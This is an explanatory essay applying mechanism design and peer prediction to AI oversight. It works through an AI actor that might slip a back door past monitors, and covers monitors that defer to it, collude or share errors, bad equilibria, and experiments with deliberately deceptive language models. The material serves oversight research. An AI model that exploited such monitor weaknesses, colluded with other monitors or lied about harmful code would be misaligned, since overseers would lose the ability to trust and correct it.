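In the usual design, one participant makes a report and a second may challenge it. A challenge forces the first participant to choose between two options, which the overseer picks so that the choice reveals whether the report was true. The overseer rewards the challenger if the report was false and fines the challenger if it was true, so the second participant gains from a challenge only when the report is false.

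### A price that depends on quality

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A good is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and the seller both know the quality, but no court can verify it. They want a contract under which they always trade and the buyer pays what the good is worth to him.

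This target is not monotonic. A sale at 10 is the right outcome when quality is low, and it doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when quality is high, since the seller cares only about money and the buyer likes the good more. The following rules achieve the target anyway:

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". If he reports "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he reports "low", the seller may challenge him. If she doesn't, he pays 10 and the game ends.
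3. If she does, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good at a test price of 6. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she also pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

To solve the game, start with the last decision and work backwards.

| Decision | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
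| Buyer accepts or refuses the test price | Accepts: 8 against 7 | Refuses: 5 against 4 |
| Seller challenges a report of "low" or lets it stand | Challenges: 15 against 10 | Lets it stand: 10 against −4 |
| Buyer reports "high" or "low" | "High": 0 against −1 | "Low": 0 against −4 |

In the first row, the buyer has already paid his fine, so it doesn't affect his choice. He compares the good's value minus 6 with half its value, and the first is larger only if the good is worth more than 12. His choice therefore reveals the quality. The seller's −4 in the second row includes 5 for her 50% chance of keeping the good. If the good were worth nothing to her, she would get −9 and still not challenge. In the third row, a buyer who lies about a high-quality good pays 9 + 6 for something worth 14. The fine has to exceed 8 because he gains 8 by accepting the test price. In equilibrium, the buyer tells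 the truth, the seller never challenges, and nobody pays a fine.

### Moore and Repullo's theorem

The mechanism is a special case of a general result. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that with three or more fully informed participants, a mechanism with at most three stages can fully implement any social choice function in what it calls an economic environment. The main requirement is a divisible good, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that the mechanism can redistribute. For any two states, some participant must also rank two outcomes in opposite orders, and both outcomes must leave everyone with some of this good. With two participants, the mechanism usually also needs an outcome that both of them dislike, such as the destruction of some of the money.

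Maskin monotonicity requires a preference reversal that involves the target outcome itself. Moore and Repullo need only a chain that starts at the target outcome and ends at a reversal. Suppose the target differs between states θ and φ. There must then be outcomes

f(θ) = a_0, a_1, …, a_l = x, a_(l+1) = y

such that, in state θ, for each step up to x, some participant likes a_k at least as well as a_(k+1). Some participant must also like x at least as well as y in θ but prefer y in φ. In the example, the chain starts with a sale at 10. Its next outcome, x, is what follows if the buyer refuses the test price, and y is what follows if he accepts. When quality is low, the seller prefers the sale at 10 to x, so she doesn't challenge. The buyer's preference between x and y reverses with the quality.

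This chain condition is necessary for any mechanism of this kind, and a stronger version is sufficient. *Subgame perfect implementation* (Vartiainen, 2007) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three or more participants. Mechanisms with stages still need a preference reversal, because every chain has to end in one.

Moore and Repullo's general mechanism includes integer games and simultaneous moves at every stage. They present it "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic". They also give a much simpler mechanism for participants who value money at a constant rate. Each participant in turn reports its own preferences, and one other participant may challenge the report. This simpler mechanism works for any social choice function if payoffs are bounded and fines are large enough. With more than two participants, only one other participant needs to know each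 participant's preferences.

### An actor that reports and a monitor that may challenge

The economics papers do not discuss the code change, but the same numbers apply to it if the actor takes the buyer's role and one monitor takes the seller's. Suppose the actor gains 10 from approval of a safe change and 14 from approval of a harmful one, perhaps because the harmful change contains a back door the actor could use later. If no monitor minds harmful changes, the target is not monotonic, because approval rises in the actor's ranking exactly when the overseer wants to block.

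The actor reports first. If it reports "harmful", the overseer blocks the change. If it reports "safe" and the monitor doesn't object, the overseer approves. If the monitor challenges, the actor pays 9 and then either buys approval for 6 or takes a free coin toss that decides between approval and a block. The monitor receives 9 if the actor buys approval, but pays 9 if the actor picks the coin toss.

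If the change is harmful, the actor would buy approval, which is worth 8 to it, rather than take the toss, which is worth 7. If the change is safe, it would take the toss, which is then worth 5, because buying approval is worth only 4. The monitor therefore gains only by challenging false reports. An actor that lied about a harmful change would end up with −1, whereas admitting the harm would give it 0.

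This mechanism works even with a monitor that wants every change approved. Such a monitor would still challenge a false report, because it would earn 9 and the change would go through anyway. Under simultaneous reports, at least one monitor had to care about the code or about honesty. This mechanism instead relies on the actor wanting harmful changes more than safe ones. If the actor gained the same from every approval, a challenge would reveal nothing.

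The overseer also needs to know roughly how much the actor gains from each kind of approval, because with gains of 10 and 14, only a test price between 5 and 7 separates the two cases. The monitor must also not collude with the actor, since an unchallenged lie is worth 14 to the pair.

### Why a little noise breaks the mechanism

So far both participants have known the state for certain, and each has known that the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues replaced this certainty with private signals that are almost always right. In their first case, the seller's signal is wrong with probability about ε and the buyer's with probability ε². If ε is 1%, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times and the buyer's once in 10,000.

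Suppose the buyer always reports his signal truthfully, and the seller expects him to. If she sees a high signal but he reports "low", she infers that his signal was low and that one of the two signals is wrong. Hers is much more likely to be the wrong one. If high and low quality were equally likely beforehand, she now thinks there is only about a 0.5% chance that quality is high. A challenge would almost certainly cost her the fine, so she lets the report stand. But then a buyer with a high signal can also report "low" and pay 10 for a good worth 14, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

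Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the seller's conclusion depends on how accurate her signal is compared with the buyer's. Randomised strategies don't restore truthful play either. Aghion and colleagues prove that, as ε shrinks, no sequence of equilibria approaches the pattern in which the buyer reports truthfully and the seller challenges whenever her signal contradicts him.

An AI actor will often know its own code better than the monitor does. Suppose actors had always been truthful, and a monitor noticed what looked like a back door in a change that the actor called safe. The monitor would conclude that it had probably misread the code, and it wouldn't risk the fine. An actor could then exploit that deference.

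Noise can also create a bad equilibrium. In a second case, the low signal is probably right when the two signals disagree. The buyer always reports "low", and the seller never challenges. If she did, the buyer would take the unexpected move as a sign that she had received a low signal, conclude that the good was worth only 10, and refuse the test price. A seller with a high signal would therefore expect about 7 − 9 = −2 from a challenge and 10 from staying silent, so she stays silent. The buyer's threat to refuse would not be credible if he knew for certain that the good was worth 14, but with noise it is credible because the challenge changes his estimate of the good's value.

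Aghion and colleagues extend this to every staged mechanism with finitely many moves. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic target under perfect information, some form of arbitrarily small noise gives it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome in at least one state. By Maskin's argument, the mechanism has a Nash equilibrium with a wrong outcome in some state even without noise. Subgame perfection then excludes this equilibrium because it relies on a threat that would not be rational to carry out. With suitable noise, a participant can hold beliefs that make carrying out the threat rational.

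Monotonic targets don't have this problem because, under mild extra conditions, mechanisms with simultaneous reports can implement them and still work with small amounts of noise. The fragile targets are therefore the ones that only staged mechanisms can implement. This gives an overseer a reason to look first for a monitor that cares about harm, since that monitor's preferences make the code target monotonic.

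The theorem shows that some, but not necessarily all, patterns of small noise cause trouble. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, considered participants who are certain of their own preferences and slightly unsure only about each other's. They found that mechanisms with two stages, in which participants move one after the other, always keep working under this kind of noise, while mechanisms with more stages often fail.

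Their example is a firm that offers a worker a high or a low wage, which the worker accepts or declines. Some workers have an outside option better than the low wage. The target is to give the high wage only to these workers, and it is not monotonic. If workers know their own options, the firm's occasional mistakes barely change the result. If the firm knows more than the workers do about whether the job is worth taking, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone gets the high wage. In that equilibrium, workers would read a low offer as a sign that they should decline it, so the firm never makes one.

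In the code example, the actor knows what it gains from approval, so a challenge can't change its mind about that. This rules out the second kind of failure, where the buyer came to doubt the good's value. But the first kind remains possible, because the mechanism has three stages and the monitor may defer to a better-informed actor.

### The mechanism in the laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a similar mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each buyer received a container worth 70 or 20 units and reported its value. If the seller did not challenge the report, the buyer paid half the reported value. If the seller challenged it, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the container for 25 if the report had been 20, or for 75 if it had been 70. If the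 buyer accepted, the seller received the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the container.

The buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from the container. Without noise, all the balls in a high-value container were red and all the balls in a low-value one were blue. In the noisy versions, 5% or 10% of the balls had the wrong colour. Each student played ten rounds without noise and ten with it, and never had the same partner twice within either set of ten.

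Even without noise, buyers who knew that the container was worth 70 reported "20" in 30.8% of cases. The rate was still about 25% in the last four rounds. The later stages worked almost as the theory predicts, with sellers challenging 93.4% of these lies and fewer than 5% of truthful reports. At those rates, buyers earned about 23 units on average by lying if they accepted the test price afterwards, compared with about 33 by telling the truth.

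The buyers lied because they misjudged how often sellers would challenge their reports. In a follow-up experiment with 90 students, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate predictions. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30.4% of truthful reports of "70", but sellers challenged only 9.1%. Buyers expected challenges to 58.7% of lies, but sellers challenged 85.0%. If buyers' beliefs had been right, they would have earned more by lying than by telling the truth. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected to lose money by it, so the incentives don't explain their honesty. Buyers who lied in every round never found out that sellers rarely challenged the truth.

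| Wrong-coloured balls | Buyers with a high signal who reported "20" |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% |
| 10% | 52.2% |

Buyers in the noisy versions were more optimistic that a lie would go unchallenged and more afraid that sellers would challenge a truthful report. In a further experiment, 1% noise produced about as many lies as 5% noise.

Aghion and colleagues also removed the sellers' right to challenge a report of "70", which sellers had no good reason to do. In the second half of these sessions, the lie rate was 7.1% without noise and 27.0% with 10% noise. An overseer can make the same simplification for the code change, since monitors don't need to challenge an actor that admits harm. According to Aghion and colleagues, such simple mechanisms are enough only when, roughly, the state affects just one side's preferences or changes both sides' preferences together.

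The lie rates are not predictions for AIs, but better reasoning would not necessarily stop AIs from lying. The students handled the later stages well, and their errors were in predicting how other people would behave. An AI actor that expected monitors to raise false alarms would have the same reason to lie.

### Reporting at the same time, with a second stage

*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage mechanism that begins with simultaneous reports. This changes the step at which truthful reporting broke down in the original mechanism, where the seller hears the buyer's report before deciding whether to contradict it and so can discount her own signal. When both report at once, neither can defer to the other's report.

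Under perfect information, their mechanisms fully implement any social choice function. The proof uses *initial rationalizability*, which assumes that participants are rational and, when the game starts, expect each other to be rational, but allows them to believe anything after a surprising move. This is weaker than assuming that everyone reasons correctly backwards from the end of the game. The mechanisms also withstand small amounts of noise about the state, but they cannot withstand every kind of small noise, because the theorem of Aghion and colleagues applies to all finite staged mechanisms for non-monotonic targets.

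In experiments, the mechanism was good at inducing truthful reports, both with and without noise. Chen and colleagues found that it produced higher rates of truth-telling than the other mechanisms they tested, and that people were willing to use it when they had the choice. The mechanism suggests that an overseer should collect the monitor's assessment before the monitor sees the actor's account of its own work.

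### What if the participants renegotiate?

Staged mechanisms rely on outcomes that nobody expects to occur, and some of these outcomes are bad for everyone. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, ask why participants would accept such an outcome when they could tear up the contract and agree on something better. If participants expect to renegotiate, the threat of a bad outcome may no longer deter them.

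Renegotiation can also remove the preference reversal that a mechanism depends on. In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, the target is *a* in the first state and *b* in the second. One participant prefers *a* to *b* in the first state and *b* to *a* in the second, so the mechanism can let that participant choose. But in the first state, both participants prefer a third outcome, *c*, to *b*. If they always renegotiate *b* to *c* in that state, and the participant who chooses likes *c* best, that participant will pick *b* to get *c*. Maskin and Moore prove that no mechanism can then achieve the target.

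The buyer and seller face a similar problem. Suppose the seller, if he wins the coin toss, has no use for the good and sells it to the buyer for half of what the buyer thinks it is worth. A buyer who refuses the test price then expects to gain three quarters of the good's value, because he has an equal chance of winning it or buying it at half its value. If the good is worth 14 to him, he expects 10.5 from refusing and gets 8 from accepting. If it is worth 10, the figures are 7.5 and 4. He refuses in both cases, so his response to a challenge no longer shows how much he values the good.

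Here the overseer could fix the mechanism by lowering the test price to 3 and raising the fine to 12. The buyer would again accept only if the good was worth 14. This fix works only if the overseer can predict how the two will bargain and can collect the fines before they bargain. Maskin and Moore conclude that lost punishments are usually a more serious problem than lost preference reversals.

Renegotiation can discourage worthwhile investment. For example, a seller might be able to invest to make a good more valuable to the buyer. If both are indifferent to risk and split any gains from renegotiation equally, no contract can give the seller more than half of the value her investment creates. She therefore won't invest if the investment costs more than half of that value, even when it is worthwhile. If the participants dislike risk, a mechanism can punish them with an immediate lottery.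 They can renegotiate its result, but only after they have borne the risk.

With the code change, the overseer has its own reason to break the agreement. An actor that pays 6 for approval reveals that its change is harmful, so the overseer would want to block it. But if the actor expects a block, it won't pay, and the monitor won't challenge. The overseer therefore has to commit in advance to approving a change it knows is harmful. It could limit the danger by honouring the actor's choice only one time in a hundred, at random, and blocking the change otherwise. The actor's preference between its two options would still reverse, although the difference in value would be a hundred times smaller.

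### Answering in turn

Stages can also change the result when nobody has a special right to challenge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies AIs that all know the answer to a question and answer in turn, each having heard the earlier answers. If they all agree, the overseer must accept their answer. If they disagree, they debate for a fixed number of rounds, and the overseer then chooses one of the answers given.

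The overseer in this model judges evidence naively. Each argument for a false answer adds 1 to that answer's score, and each argument for the true answer adds 1 + λ, where λ is small. Every AI makes one argument per round, so the answer with more supporters wins. If both answers have the same number of supporters and λ is positive, the true answer wins after enough rounds.

The overseer then selects one supporter of the winning answer at random. The selected AI receives 1, so each of k supporters expects 1/k. Each AI also gets a small payoff ε if the overseer is right. In Sornwanee's main case, truth is slightly easier to argue for (λ > 0) and the AIs mildly prefer the overseer to be wrong (ε < 0). In equilibrium, all the AIs answer correctly if their number is even and wrongly if it is odd.

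Take three monitors and a harmful change, and start with the last monitor:

- Monitor 3 joins the other two if they agree, since a lone dissenter loses. If they disagree, its answer decides the result. It will be one of two supporters of the winning answer in either case, so its mild preference settles the matter, and it says "safe".
- Monitor 2 can foresee this. If monitor 1 said "harmful", agreeing would make monitor 2 one of three supporters of the winning answer. Saying "safe" makes it one of two, because monitor 3 will follow. If monitor 1 said "safe", dissent would lose. Monitor 2 says "safe" in both cases.
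- Monitor 1 would be alone if it said "harmful", so it says "safe" as well.

With two monitors, a disagreement leads to a tied debate, which the true answer wins. Suppose the true answer is "harmful". If monitor 1 reports "safe", monitor 2 does better by contradicting it, because it then wins the debate and is certain to be selected, whereas agreeing would give it only a half chance. If monitor 1 reports "harmful", monitor 2 agrees, because it would lose a debate. Monitor 1 therefore reports "harmful", and monitor 2 does the same. This reasoning extends to larger even numbers of monitors. An AI gives the wrong answer only if more than half of all the AIs have already given it, which never happens in equilibrium.

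Sornwanee also shows that the pattern flips when truth is slightly harder to argue for (λ is negative) and the AIs mildly prefer the overseer to be right (ε is positive). An odd number of AIs then answers correctly, and an even number answers wrongly. The result depends on which answer wins ties when the number is even, and on what the AIs prefer when it is odd, since there are then no ties.

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and requires the AIs to care much more about selection than about whether the overseer is right (|ε| < 1/n² for n AIs). It also depends on splitting the reward among supporters of the winning answer. If each supporter received a full unit, monitor 2 would no longer gain by contradicting a false answer. It would agree instead, and with two monitors, both would answer wrongly.

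All the AIs must also have the same mild preference and know that the others share it. Suppose only the last of three monitors slightly preferred the overseer to be right. It would settle any disagreement in favour of the truth, so the first two would tell the truth as well. If only monitor 1 or only monitor 2 had this preference, nothing would change. An overseer that uses an odd number of monitors and trusts one slightly more than the others should therefore have that one answer last.

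## Scoring one AI's report against another's

A monitor that reads a code change may be unable to determine with certainty whether the change is harmful, and the overseer may have only other monitors' reports to check its report against. *Peer scoring*, which economists usually call peer prediction, rewards each monitor according to how well its report predicts another monitor's report. This can work because the monitors read the same code, so one monitor's assessment is evidence about the others' assessments.

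Rewarding monitors for agreeing is not enough. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why with an example about product ratings, whose numbers also fit the code change. Suppose half of all changes are safe, and each monitor finds nothing suspicious in 85% of safe changes and 45% of harmful ones. A monitor that finds something suspicious should still think there is a 54% chance that the next monitor will find nothing. If the overseer rewards matching reports, that monitor does better by reporting "clean".

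### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probabilities it stated and what then happened. The rule is *strictly proper* if the forecaster maximises its expected payment only by stating the probabilities it really believes. One such rule is the quadratic rule. If the forecast q gave probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurred, the payment is

S(q, x) = 2q(x) − Σ_y q(y)².

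A forecaster that believes p but states q expects to receive

Σ_x p(x)² − Σ_x (p(x) − q(x))².

The forecaster can't change the first sum. The second is the squared distance between its believed and stated probabilities, which is zero only if they are the same. The logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln q(x), is also strictly proper.

In the method of Miller and colleagues, a monitor reports only "clean" or "suspicious", and the overseer works out what an honest monitor with that impression would predict about a second monitor's report. The overseer then scores this prediction against the second monitor's actual report. With the numbers above, a report of "clean" becomes a 71% forecast that the second monitor will also report "clean", and a report of "suspicious" becomes a 54% forecast that it will report "clean". If the second monitor is honest, a monitor that found something suspicious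 has an expected score under the logarithmic rule of −0.69 for reporting "suspicious" and −0.75 for reporting "clean", so it does best by being honest. (The overseer can add a constant to make the scores positive.) The method requires only that different impressions lead to different forecasts.

The idea comes from auction theory, where Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can use the correlation between bidders' private valuations to learn those valuations and take all of the bidders' gains from trade. Their condition is that no bidder type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, which *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) calls convex independence. Miller and colleagues applied the same idea to ratings, but their overseer has to know how the raters' impressions are correlated. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian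 truth serum" (2004) avoids this requirement by also asking participants to predict how others will answer, then rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted.

### Peer scoring with unlimited rewards

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AIs do as well as what they report. Each AI first reports its *type*, meaning all its private information, including what it believes about the other AIs. The overseer then tells each AI what to do. Their Proposition 7 gives AI i the reward

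r_i = Λ [2β_i(t_others | t_i) − Σ β_i(· | t_i)²] − u_i(a, θ | t_i).

Here t_i is the type that AI i reports, t_others are the other AIs' reports, and β_i(· | t_i) is what an AI of the reported type would believe about the others' types. The bracket is the quadratic score of those beliefs, and the overseer chooses the scale Λ. The last term subtracts the payoff that an AI of the reported type would get from the actions a in state θ. The reward is minus infinity if any AI reports a type that the overseer considers impossible or if the actions differ from the target.

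The proposition states that, with two or more AIs and a large enough Λ, honesty and obedience form an equilibrium for any target that the AIs are able to carry out. It assumes finitely many possible types and requires any two types of the same AI to have different beliefs about the others. The proof compares an AI's options:

1. Disobedience costs an infinite amount, so the AI follows instructions whatever it reported.
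2. If it was honest, the subtracted payoff cancels its real one, which leaves only the score.
3. If it lied, the overseer subtracts the wrong payoff, and the AI gains at most some finite amount M. But its expected score falls by Λ times the squared distance between its true beliefs and those of the type it reported. If δ is the smallest such distance between any two types, the AI loses at least Λδ.

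Honesty is therefore a best reply whenever Λ is at least M/δ.

This is why the overseer needs to be able to offer unlimited rewards. In the code example, the forecasts of 54% and 71% give δ ≈ 0.062, so if a monitor gains 100 units from approval, a scale of about 1,600 is enough. If the forecasts were only one percentage point apart, the same formula would give a scale of 500,000. Bergemann and colleagues can allow scales this large because they treat an AI's rewards as free. For the same reason, their overseer doesn't try to recover the rewards it gives, so they need only different beliefs and not Crémer and McLean's stronger condition.

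The overseer can use this formula only if it knows what every possible type believes about the others and can observe the AIs' actions. The reward generally also depends on the true state, so the overseer would have to learn the state before it can set the reward. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark.

### The example with two types

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two agents and a state that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If the state is 1, both agents have type H. If the state is 0, one agent, chosen at random, has type L and the other has type H. The human wants both agents to choose action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, and gets a payoff of 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Each agent gains one unit from choosing action 1, whatever the state.

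In the code-change example, state 1 means the change is safe, and action 1 is a vote to approve it. A type L monitor has found a flaw, and a type H monitor has found nothing. If the change is harmful, exactly one of the two monitors finds the flaw.

An agent of type H believes that the other has type H with probability 2/3 and type L with probability 1/3. The squares of these probabilities add up to 5/9. A report of H therefore scores 2 × 2/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other also reports H, and 2 × 1/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if the other reports L. An agent of type L is certain that the other has type H, so a report of L scores 2 − 1 = 1 against H and 0 − 1 = −1 against L.

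| Report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L | Expected score for type H | Expected score for type L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last two columns assume that the other agent is honest. Either type then gains 2/9 by being honest. Type H gets 5/9 instead of 1/3, and type L gets 1 instead of 7/9. Any positive Λ is enough here, because both types value the actions equally and an agent gains nothing outside the score by lying. The overseer instructs both agents to choose 1 if both report H and 0 otherwise. The human gets the full payoff of 1.

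The same rules also have a bad equilibrium, which is not in the paper but follows from the scores in the table. Suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever their types. Agent 1 scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched to L. Agent 2 scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it switched to H, so neither agent gains by switching, whatever its type. The overseer then always orders action 0, which is right only in state 0, and the human's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. In the code example, the second monitor raises an alarm about every change and the overseer blocks them all, which it could do without any monitors.

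Agent 1 earns less in this equilibrium than the average of 2/3 that each agent would earn under honest play, but it can't restore honest play alone. In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6. Each then earns 2/3 on average, the same as under honest play, and the human again gets 1/2. The agents don't need to agree on their lies in either equilibrium, though agreement would give them further options. Both equilibria are consistent with Proposition 7, which claims only partial implementation.

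If every monitor knows the state for certain and knows that the others do too, each honest forecast is certain. The quadratic score is then 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The scheme is in effect the paid majority vote and has the same bad equilibria.

### Making honesty pay best

An overseer that cannot remove bad equilibria might at least give them lower payoffs than the honest one. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the honest equilibrium of peer prediction typically does not have the highest expected payoff. With the numbers from Miller and colleagues, two honest monitors average about −0.63 each under the logarithmic rule. Two monitors that always say "clean" are also in equilibrium, and they get −0.34 each. For participants in symmetric positions with two possible impressions, the 2016 paper shows how to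 choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that the honest equilibrium has a higher payoff than any other.

This gets harder when the overseer doesn't know how the monitors' impressions are correlated. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, without this knowledge, a large class of mechanisms can't score honesty strictly higher than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels. If all three monitors say "safe" when they mean "harmful" and "harmful" when they mean "safe", their reports predict one another exactly as well as honest reports do. The paper also gives a mechanism in which honesty scores as high as any such relabelling and higher than every other symmetric equilibrium.

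Another approach is to reward a monitor only for improving the forecast of another monitor's report. Monitors that always say "clean" then get no reward, because their reports add no information. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) credits an earlier mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu with guaranteeing that such uninformative equilibria give lower rewards than honesty, even when the participants answer only one question. These equilibria still exist, however, and monitors that gain from approvals may prefer them unless the scoring rewards are large enough to outweigh that gain.

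### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism to language models. Several *participant* models answer the same question. A separate *expert* model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives

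log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the *source* is the participant receiving the score and the *target* is the one whose answer the expert predicts. The participants take turns in these roles. The overseer doesn't need to know the correct answer, or what each type of participant believes about the others, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are correlated, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. Without shared beliefs, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population. For a question with two answers, modest differences in belief, and a tolerance of 0.1 for both the possible gain from lying and the chance of failure,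 their proof requires more than 500 participants and as many experts. It therefore provides no guarantee for three monitors, though fewer than 500 might be enough in practice.

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains and hid the correct answers from the scoring procedure. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, so the experiment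 doesn't show that the method would work with a deceptive majority.

For evaluation, Qiu and colleagues varied the sizes of the experts and participants and tested whether scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer scores became more useful as participants grew larger relative to the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can work out less of the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's prediction and receives a larger penalty. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

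The advantage of a weak expert reverses when the expert is larger. In a comparison with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked the correctness of individual answers:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation for peer scores | Correlation for direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
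| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer scores than right ones. The size gap doesn't fully explain this, because in another test an expert with 7 billion parameters scored an honest 1.5-billion-parameter model above its deceptive twin on 81% of questions. Across all pairings, the success rate ranged from 44% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Average peer scores tracked average accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and inversely in general knowledge (−0.56).

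Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers. An overseer that follows this advice still needs some ground truth, and has to assume that an expert that works on those tasks also works on tasks the overseer can't check.

The proofs cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. In an experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, any one model generally still did better by being honest, but direct comparisons gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive. An overseer with three monitors should therefore worry about any two of them deceiving it in the same way.

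### When models share their mistakes

Peer scoring needs correlated reports, but the correlation may come from the code or from mistakes the monitors share. Monitors with similar training might all trust well-commented code, for example, and their reports would then predict one another well even if comments had nothing to do with safety.

Shared mistakes can also remove the reason to be honest. Suppose a monitor notices a back door that it knows the other two will miss. It expects both of them to report "safe" whether or not there is a back door, so the condition of Proposition 7 fails. No payment based on those reports, however large, can make it profitable to say "harmful" when there is a back door and "safe" when there isn't.

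Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges showed this preference even after adjustment for accuracy.

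Newer studies estimate how many independent opinions a panel provides. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the effective number as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. In the main test, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Under the formula used for this estimate, adding more similar judges would never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often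 than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although some of the items divide human readers too.

Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they found that applying a common method of preference training to smaller models did not produce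 the same effect.

The errors of frontier models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. More independent votes don't help if too many of them are wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining different models can improve accuracy, but only to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated. Repeated answers from one model can be a better indication of confidence but less accurate, because the model repeats its own mistakes.

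*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, compared with 60% on a somewhat different measure used by Kim and colleagues. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. When the majority was wrong, a minority often had the correct answer, and scoring models against one another is least helpful in such cases.

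### Occasional checks against the truth

An overseer that can establish the truth in a few cases may not need peer scoring. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied a simple alternative. With some probability, the overseer checks the true answer and rewards the participant for agreeing with it. Otherwise it gives a fixed reward whatever the participant reported. They show that this gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms that also check some answers.

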